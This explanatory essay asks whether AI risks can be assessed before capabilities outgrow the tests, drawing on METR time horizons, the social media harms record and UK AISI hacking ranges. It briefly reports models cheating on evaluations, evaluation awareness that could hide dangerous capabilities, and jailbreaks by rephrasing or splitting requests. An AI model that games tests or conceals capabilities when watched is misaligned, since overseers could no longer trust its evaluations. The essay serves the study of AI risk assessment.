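# Can the risks of AI be understood in time if its development cannot be stopped?

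## What it means for AI to outpace risk assessment

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and whether the safeguards are enough. Companies, governments and independent testers mainly assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and operate computers with little supervision. The field is young. Britain and the United States founded the first government institutes for testing such models in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the models have improved quickly since.

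The worry that assessment cannot keep up is nearly as old as the institutes. In spring 2024 the Financial Times reported that AI was outpacing risk assessment because new models were outgrowing the tests that businesses and public bodies used to judge them. Such reports echo an older image, used by the physicist Stephen Hawking among others, of a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. The image is hard to test because there is no common unit for measuring power and wisdom.

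### Halting, understanding and timing

Many people who build or study AI believe that nobody can halt its development, but that researchers can study and reduce its dangers. Critics answer that AI's capabilities grow faster than anyone can assess them. The dispute conflates three claims: that nobody can stop the development of more capable models, temporarily or permanently; that research can establish what the risks are; and that the findings can arrive early enough to change, for example, a release, a safeguard or a law.

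Each of these could be true or false on its own. Researchers might work out exactly how much a model helps an amateur break into a hospital's network, but publish the result after two successors have replaced it. Governments might stop all training for five years and still understand the existing models no better. Even if nobody can stop development, it may be possible to slow it, which would give assessors more time for each model. OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

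Anyone who gives up on halting AI development relies heavily on the claim that its risks can be understood in time. A halt protects people even from dangers that nobody understands, whereas knowledge protects them only if it reaches someone who can still act on it.

### What a risk assessment consists of

The general procedure for assessing AI's risks is the one engineers already used for aircraft and medical devices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into five stages. An organisation first sets the scope and decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each harm would be, compares the result with the limits it set, and reduces the risk until it falls within them. For a frontier model, this means in practice describing threats, testing capabilities and safeguards,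 and making a decision.

A threat description sets out who might use a model to cause which harm, and what they would need from it. For example, a novice might want to make a biological weapon but lack laboratory skill. A capability evaluation then tests whether the model can provide what that person lacks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much work an evaluation can take. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, connects a model to tools, adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and human reviewers must check for runs that the model passed by cheating.

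Safeguard testing checks whether the model's defences hold when someone attacks them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, finds that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Then somebody, normally the developer, has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. That decision doesn't require certainty about the risks. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

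In November 2025, METR, an outside evaluator, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, focusing on two threats, one of which was AI that speeds up AI research. It concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. METR based this conclusion on an aggressive six-month extrapolation of its test results, the model's written reasoning, and what OpenAI told it about things like training and expected capabilities. It added that it could not rule out a break in the trend. Findings like this hold only for a limited time, and the tests behind them can also become inadequate as models improve. In May 2026, METR posted a notice that its task suite no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours.

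Developers carry out or commission most of this work, and most of it is voluntary. Governments also do some. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up testing bodies. It also lists five companies with voluntary testing arrangements with the US government: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft. Outside assessors depend on what a company shows them and lets them publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors had high access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because it said the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers outside the company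 could not check the reasoning, so only some people had the knowledge in time.

Even thorough testing before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI model will be afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an evaluation gap. Part of the reason is that real users bring tools, permissions and purposes that differ from those in the tests. Another is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This ability has become more common and could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed.

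### Why knowledge tends to come late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer technologies that let them discover mistakes early and undo them at little cost.

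AI fits his scheme unevenly. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose learned numerical settings anyone can download. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily. People also come to depend on AI quickly. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the time of the 2026 safety report.

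Legal scholars, including Gary Marchant, who co-edited a 2011 book on the subject, use the term "pacing problem" to describe how statutes and regulators lag behind the technology they govern. Legislators write rules for existing products and revise those rules slowly. Faster science would not fix this, because a parliament that learned of a danger on the day it arose would still need months or years to pass a law.

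For AI, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried that late corrections would be too expensive; with AI, the early correction may also be wrong. Which mistake is worse depends on the harm in question. Waiting is worse, for example, when the risk is an epidemic, which can't be undone, and the early measure is a reporting rule that a legislature can repeal if it proves useless.

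### The timing condition

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reduce the worry to an inequality between two lengths of time. The first is the typical interval between consequential changes in the AI systems that people deploy. The second is the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. Trouble is possible when

$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

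Suppose a company releases a much stronger model every four months but needs six months to test each one, decide what to do and fix the problems. The next model then always comes out before the assessment of the last one is finished.

The inequality proves less than it seems to, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. A model without access to a payment system, for example, cannot misuse that access, however capable it becomes. Ten small changes may also matter less than one large one. Sienicki and Sienicki count only changes that reach deployment, so the company can also postpone a release until the response is ready. Postponement helps less if the company is already using the unreleased model to build the next one. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR claimed in a study of Anthropic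 that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's AI progress.

A widening gap between capability and control is a further claim and needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}$ for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap widens when the first grows faster than the second. To show that this is happening, someone would have to measure both repeatedly on one fixed scale, perhaps by counting the attacks of a given difficulty that a model can mount and the share that safeguards stop. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no such scale and treat the formula as shorthand. They point out that a widening gap may stay within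 a safe margin for some time, and that a constant gap may already be too wide.

Whether AI is outpacing risk assessment can depend on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no true interval scale, meaning one on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Suppose we measure capability by the length of software task a model can complete, counted in human working time. If this length doubles every 3.6 months and every finding arrives six months after the model it describes, the finding always concerns a model whose task length is about a third of the current best, since $2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2$. The finding is about 80 minutes behind when the best model manages two-hour tasks, and about 27 hours behind when it manages 40-hour tasks. The gap grows twentyfold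 in hours while the ratio stays the same.

### Half an hour or a working week

Those task lengths are close to real ones. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves, could "reliably" finish some coding jobs that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest measurements. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. The February and November figures measure different things, so the difference between half an hour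 and 40 hours does not represent an eightyfold increase in nine months.

METR has skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter, because it is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%. Both horizons describe the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

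GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The safety report's half hour therefore looks like an 80% figure, since the report uses the word "reliably" and relies on evidence from before December 2025. Faisal gives no success rate for the work week, but METR usually leads with the 50% horizon. If the week is a 50% figure, it should be compared with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, which gives about seventeenfold growth in fifteen months. That is close to the eighteenfold growth that doubling every 3.6 months would give.

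The best models had also advanced before the safety report came out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January the longest 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, though with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

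| System | Success rate | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Leading agents, safety report of February 2026 | "reliably" | about 30 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 50% | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 50% | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | not given | about a work week |

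Risk assessment does lag behind AI development, and most of the lag arose after the measurements were made. METR can test a model in weeks, but the second international report came out thirteen months after the first, which appeared in January 2025. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows about twelvefold in that time. A policymaker who relied only on the yearly report would have worked from a figure that was already out of date when it was published.

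The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more secure than any single horizon. METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, and the new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). The November suite is a bigger change because it adds much longer tasks and most of its human times are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data on 228 tasks, found that a different statistical model predicted success better overall than METR's own. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would move old and new horizons together, so it would affect the growth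 rate less. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also change the doubling time.

The kind of work matters more than the statistics. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Naam (2026), compared METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. By Faisal's account, the horizon on real work at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, both below the half hour in the safety report. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly nine and six hours respectively. Real assignments may include some that nobody could complete, which would lower the internal figures, an objection Naam discusses.

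METR's new tasks also support this. Its staff asked models to design evaluations for METR to use and judged none of the results useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. If a harm would require this kind of judgment, assessors probably have more time than the chart suggests. But the faster figure is the better guide to the threat of models breaking into computer networks, because a machine can check whether an attack worked.

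## Social media: harms studied after billions had joined

METR can test a new AI model in weeks, but economists did not publish the first strong evidence of how Facebook affected its original users until sixteen years after the site opened to the public. By then, more than half the world had a social media account. People who doubt that anyone can understand AI's risks in time often point to this history. The delay had more than one cause. Some harms seem to have surprised everybody, but staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, knew about others years before the public did, and better forecasting would not have helped in those cases.

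### From launch to judgment

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college and opened to everyone in September 2006. The share of American adults using some form of social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) reports that about 4.3 billion people worldwide had an account by 2021.

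Warnings about social media came fairly early but rested on little evidence. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics cautioned doctors about "Facebook depression". The experiments of that period were too small and short to show what years of use do to a population. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) lists the earlier randomised studies of Facebook, starting with one from 2011 in which 63 students spent three minutes looking at either their own profile or a mirror. In another, from 2014, 84 college women spent twenty minutes either browsing Facebook or reading about ocelots.

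Binding rules came later still, and the first ones dealt with other problems. In 2017 Germany passed a law on illegal posts, which Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, calls an overly blunt reaction to a crisis. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier write that the only act of the US Congress meant to rein in the platforms' social and political effects was the law against TikTok, which legislators passed because they feared Chinese influence and data collection.

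| Event | Date | Years since Facebook opened to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook opens to everyone | September 2006 | 0 |
| Paediatricians warn of "Facebook depression" | 2011 | about 5 |
| Germany passes its law on illegal posts | 2017 | about 11 |
| Meta staff call some features "addictive-like" in an internal report | 2018 | about 12 |
| First large randomised study appears | March 2020 | 13½ |
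| A former employee leaks Facebook's internal research | September 2021 | 15 |
| Study of Facebook's arrival at colleges appears | November 2022 | 16 |
| US Surgeon General issues an advisory on young people's mental health | May 2023 | almost 17 |
| EU law obliges the largest platforms to assess their own risks | August 2023 | 17 |
| Australia bars under-16s from holding accounts | December 2025 | 19 |
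| A New Mexico court finds Meta responsible for a public nuisance | August 2026 | 20 |

Counting from 2006 overstates the assessment lag for features that came later, such as the like button, which Facebook added in 2009. But it also understates the problem, because the college study measures the effect of Facebook as it existed between 2004 and 2006, and the product had changed greatly by the time the result appeared sixteen years later. Someone with access to the survey answers, which date from the years around Facebook's expansion, could have done much the same analysis a decade earlier.

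### What happened when people quit, and when Facebook arrived

In autumn 2018 Allcott and three fellow economists recruited 2,743 American Facebook users. They asked each how much money it would take to stay off the site for four weeks, kept those who would accept less than $102, and randomly chose some of them to be paid for deactivating their accounts before the midterm elections. The economists found that the people who quit spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They continued to use Facebook less after the payments stopped.

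A much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, found smaller gains. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.04, compared with people who left for only one week.

Trials like these have a built-in weakness. The participants know that they have quit, and someone is paying them for it, which may colour their answers. They are adults, and they leave for weeks while everybody they know stays. Braghieri and colleagues avoided these problems by using an accident of history: Facebook reached American colleges at different times. They combined the dates for 775 colleges with seventeen waves of a national survey of student health. If mental health got worse at a college that had just received Facebook, and got worse by more than it did over the same months at a college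 still waiting for it, the extra deterioration is the estimate of Facebook's effect:

$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{with, after}} - Y_{\text{with, before}}) - (Y_{\text{waiting, after}} - Y_{\text{waiting, before}})$$

Here $Y$ is a college's average score on an index of poor mental health. The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the colleges and any shock, such as a recession, that affects all students alike. Because it does not remove a trend that would have affected the colleges that got Facebook early anyway, Braghieri and colleagues let each group of colleges follow its own linear trend. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey wave, who had had Facebook for different lengths of time.

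The arrival of Facebook raised the index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The effect grew with longer exposure and was larger among students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that people felt worse because Facebook made it easier to compare their lives unfavourably with others'.

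*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a discussion on a statistics blog, counts the study by Braghieri and colleagues among the few in a poor field whose design may support conclusions about cause. The study's estimate for college students in the mid-2000s is fairly secure. Its calculation that Facebook explains about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades is less secure, because it applies that early estimate to twenty years in which the product kept changing. Braghieri and colleagues themselves call the assumptions relatively strong.

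### The quarrel over teenagers

Neither study covered teenagers at school, the group that lawmakers worry about most. The evidence on this group is mixed. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* how observational studies often find worrying associations between social media use and poor mental health, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Many reviewers trust the trials more and conclude that the worry is overstated.

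That conclusion depends on what the trials measure. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that a trial usually has one person quit while her friends stay on. She may lose touch with them, which would hide any benefit from quitting. Critics of social media ask what would happen if the whole class quit together. The college study comes closer to answering this, since Facebook reached a whole campus at once, but nobody has repeated it with fourteen-year-olds and Instagram.

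Reviews of the wider literature have mostly not found the case for harm proven. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in late 2023 that published research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. The news site Techdirt headlined its report on the review *Yet Another Massive Study Says There's No Evidence* of inherent harm to teenagers, which goes further than the finding. The review did not establish that social media is safe, either. A more recent survey of five years of studies, *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, still finds the methods too weak for robust causal claims. It does document many risks that young users meet, including sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays.

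Courts have been more willing to decide. In August 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing cause of a mental health crisis among the state's young people (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*). Three experts for Meta had testified that scientific studies do not definitively show causation. The judge called their approach restrictive and preferred witnesses who weighed all the evidence together. *The Case Against Social Media*, an essay on the website After Babel, takes a similar approach, presenting surveys, testimony from company insiders and other evidence as a lawyer would to a jury.

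In the New Mexico case, Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, estimated that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That is about one in ten of all children that age in the state. Together, these figures imply that nearly half of the children had at least one such concern, so the category must be broad. Ward used a 2023 survey of students and adjusted for the other influences it recorded. This method can mistake effect for cause if unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media. The court found his analysis reasonable, and it may have been good enough for a civil case, but it is weaker scientific evidence than the college study.

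Sceptics can also point to history. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Similar alarms followed about comic books, television and video games, and most of them look exaggerated now. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge who has studied such scares, said in an earlier interview with Neri, *The Need for Nuance in the Tech Use Debate*, that the effects looked small and that science needed time to do its work properly. This record is a good reason to doubt any new alarm at first, but it can't settle a particular case. In this case, the company's own researchers were among those raising the alarm.

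### What Meta knew

Nobody seems to have predicted in 2005 that Facebook, then a directory of student profiles, would make students more depressed by showing them other people's parties, so that harm had to be discovered later. Much of what the public has learned since then comes from research that Meta had already done.

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook answered that the figure referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that for eleven of the twelve problems in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The research relied on what teenagers reported about themselves, so it did not prove cause and effect. The leak did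 show that the company had studied the question and kept the results private. The US Senate held a hearing on the subject within weeks.

The New Mexico trials produced more internal evidence. Witnesses described a 2018 report in which staff had called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". In June 2019 an internal test found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to people it classed as groomers belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in October 2020 that the People You May Know feature accounted for 80% of the contacts between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. According to an August 2022 presentation, 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

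Meta published regular reports on how often content broke its rules. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found them inadequate, partly because users had to go through several menus to reach them. An expert witness said the reports measured Meta's success at detecting problems, which is a poor indication of how often teenagers encountered them.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. A day later a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change its service for the state's teenagers for five years. The changes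 include monthly limits on use and restrictions on notifications, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*.

Meta has appealed against the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal against the New Mexico ruling. It maintains that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

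These documents are limited evidence, because lawyers selected them and a researcher who writes "addictive-like" in a slide has not measured addiction. Still, going by the court record, ignorance could explain the delay for roughly the first twelve years after 2006, but in the eight years between the 2018 report and the judgment, the company had warnings from its own staff and a commercial reason not to act on them. A May 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.

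The penalties have not changed that calculation much. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned by the combined $942 million, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The sum is less than six days' profit. The trials may even have given companies a reason not to study harm, because a firm that had never studied its teenage users would have had far fewer incriminating documents to hand over. AI developers who test their own models face the same problem, since their results could also be used against them.

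### Why the science was slow

Orben later became much less patient. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, published in Science in 2025, she and J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and the public at Cornell, argued that research on digital harms is too slow to be useful and that the companies benefit from this. The paper opens with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner who died in 2017. A coroner later attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content does harm. Her father, Ian Russell, had her phone, but technology companies took years to hand over data about her last months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*.

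Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which companies put too little money into safety research, so the work falls to university scientists, who have neither the data nor the funds to do it quickly. Good causal evidence arrives late or never. Governments hesitate to regulate without it, and companies that face no regulation have even less reason to pay for research. Meanwhile, the product changes every week and shows each user something different, so a finding can be out of date before it is published.

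Part of this delay is avoidable. Platforms routinely run randomised experiments to see which designs keep people scrolling. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified in New Mexico, said very short experiments were common practice at Meta and that the company could instead measure value to users over a longer period. In 2018, the economists had to recruit and pay volunteers, but Meta could have run a similar study on millions of accounts.

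Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. At present, scientists must often show that a feature causes harm before anyone will try a safer version. Under the proposal, a panel of experts or affected people would decide how much evidence is needed, and researchers would test remedies while still studying the harm. If a company obstructed outside researchers and kept its own safety tests secret, the panel would require less evidence. The University of Cambridge, in its summary of the paper, also mentions public registries where people could report harms. Another idea, a "Bad if true" list, would rank unconfirmed harms so that researchers know where to look.

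Suppose that several hundred parents report that late-night notifications keep their children awake. A platform could switch off these notifications for a random half of its teenage users for two months and compare how the two groups sleep. If the parents are wrong, the company switches the notifications back on and little is lost. Acting on weaker evidence would produce more false alarms, as the history of media scares suggests, but a false alarm does less harm when it leads to a test like this one than when it leads to a national ban.

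### Australia's ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists ten platforms that the law covers. The law is one of the few large attempts to correct social media after it was already in wide use, and the government has arranged to study it while it is in force. The regulator surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before the law took effect, and surveyed about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026) gives the first results.

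After Australia's social media ban for under-16s took effect, the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Use with or without an account fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Most children with accounts had kept them without using a workaround. The most common reason, given by 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked their age. Children messaged and played online games more often than before. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

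Children's well-being hardly changed, but the survey could not have detected a benefit, so this result does not show that social media was never the problem, as opponents could claim. If every child who stopped gained as much as the adults who quit Facebook in 2018, about 0.09 standard deviations, the average gain across all children would be about 0.004, because only 4.4% stopped. The random error in a survey of a thousand people is around 0.03, roughly eight times as large.

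The law may have changed what children expect of one another. Agreement that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer children thought that those without it were missing out. If teenagers stay on these platforms mainly because their friends do, this shift could matter more later than the account figures do now. The eSafety Commissioner is due to finish a twelve-month survey this December and to hold the last one at the end of 2027. The government already plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. Britain isn't waiting for the later results either and expects to bring in a similar ban in 2027, according to Sky News' *Most Australian teens still on social media despite landmark ban* (2026).

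The weak start fits what Collingridge predicted about correcting a technology once people have built their lives around it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The best-known version of the comparison, Sanders and Schneier's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), lists five attributes that made social media harmful and that AI shares. Advertising rewarded platforms for holding people's attention, and it would be harder to spot in a chatbot, where a paid recommendation can look like an honest answer. Platforms watched their users closely to target adverts, and a personal assistant would learn far more about its user than a news feed does. Virality spread outrage and falsehood, which AI can now produce in bulk. Lock-in made platforms painful to leave, and an assistant that knows someone's life would be hard to replace. Finally, a few firms gained monopoly power and used their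 wealth to block laws.

All five concern business models and market power. They explain much about chatbots as consumer products but very little about what a frontier model could do for someone who wants to do harm. A charity that sold no adverts and had no market power could still release a model that helps someone attack a hospital's network.

Sanders and Schneier also argue that "it's not too late" this time, because everyone has seen what happened with social media. In their 2025 article, they describe the opening of Facebook in 2006 as a pivotal moment, when the public accepted a free service that made money from its attention and data, and they complain that policy debates did not take place at the time. The court record is a reason to be less optimistic than they are, because Meta also had warnings, from 2018 at the latest, and did not change enough in response to avoid being taken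 to court.

AI is in some respects a harder case than social media because it spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, as Vykhrest notes, while the share of American adults on social media took fourteen years to rise from 5% to 79%. A study of AI that took as long as the college study did would come too late to be useful.

The leading AI developers routinely test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and outsiders check some of the work, whereas no one ran a safety evaluation on Facebook before it opened to the public. But those tests mostly look for sudden, severe misuse. They reveal little about how a year of daily conversation affects a lonely teenager, which is the kind of question that took social media researchers so long. For that kind of harm, the social media precedent applies almost unchanged. An outside researcher can question a chatbot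 directly, which is easier than reconstructing someone else's feed, but as with social media, the company holds the data, and only it has the records of what users and the chatbot said to each other.

The speed of the harm matters most. Social media's harm built up slowly and was spread thinly over millions of people, so it was hard to see, but there was still time to respond once someone noticed it. An attack on a power grid would be obvious within minutes, but the damage would already be done. Waiting for strong evidence about social media allowed a great deal of harm. After a sudden catastrophe, it may be too late to use the evidence, so assessors must rely on tests and threat descriptions made beforehand.

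Some technologies are also easier to reverse than others. Meta can switch off a feature such as autoplay in an afternoon, though for some features it took lawsuits to make that happen. Nobody can switch off an open-weight AI model once others have downloaded it.

AI companies could have better incentives than social media companies did, because the law may protect them less. Section 230, an American law of 1996, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Carozza and Nossel, who both sit on the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025) that legal experts largely agree the law will not protect companies in the same way for what their chatbots write. Families have already sued, including the relatives of a 14-year-old who killed himself hoping to join a chatbot in the afterlife. Character.AI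 invoked the constitutional right to free speech against their claims but agreed to settle in January 2026. If such claims succeed, an AI company will have a reason to look for harm early that Facebook lacked for most of its history. Lawsuits will do less to prevent harms so large that no company could pay for them.

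## Government hacking tests that models outgrew

Measuring how well an AI model can hack takes far less time than measuring what Facebook did to its users. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government's technology department, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, but the models keep outgrowing its tests. AISI spent five months building its hardest test, and two OpenAI models passed it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

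### From puzzles to simulated networks

AISI first asked chatbots questions about hacking, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In 2024 the best models could barely complete the beginner-level tasks. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

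Each of these challenges tests one skill, whereas a real attack on a company links dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model works through alone. The model must plan, combine what it learns in different parts of the network and recover when something fails. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps by AISI's count, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

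AISI usually lets a model attempt this range ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and users pay for them. AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and reached the end in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

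Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so some of its failed runs might have succeeded with a higher one. Successful runs also need checking, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

### April to December 2026

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It could not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones, and AISI attributed its skill partly to general progress in programming and autonomy, The Decoder reported. If so, a company can't keep hacking ability out of a model just by not training it to hack.

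AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few runs, chance could explain the improvement on The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI concluded that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of the same model. A finding can therefore go out of date without the company releasing a model under a new name.

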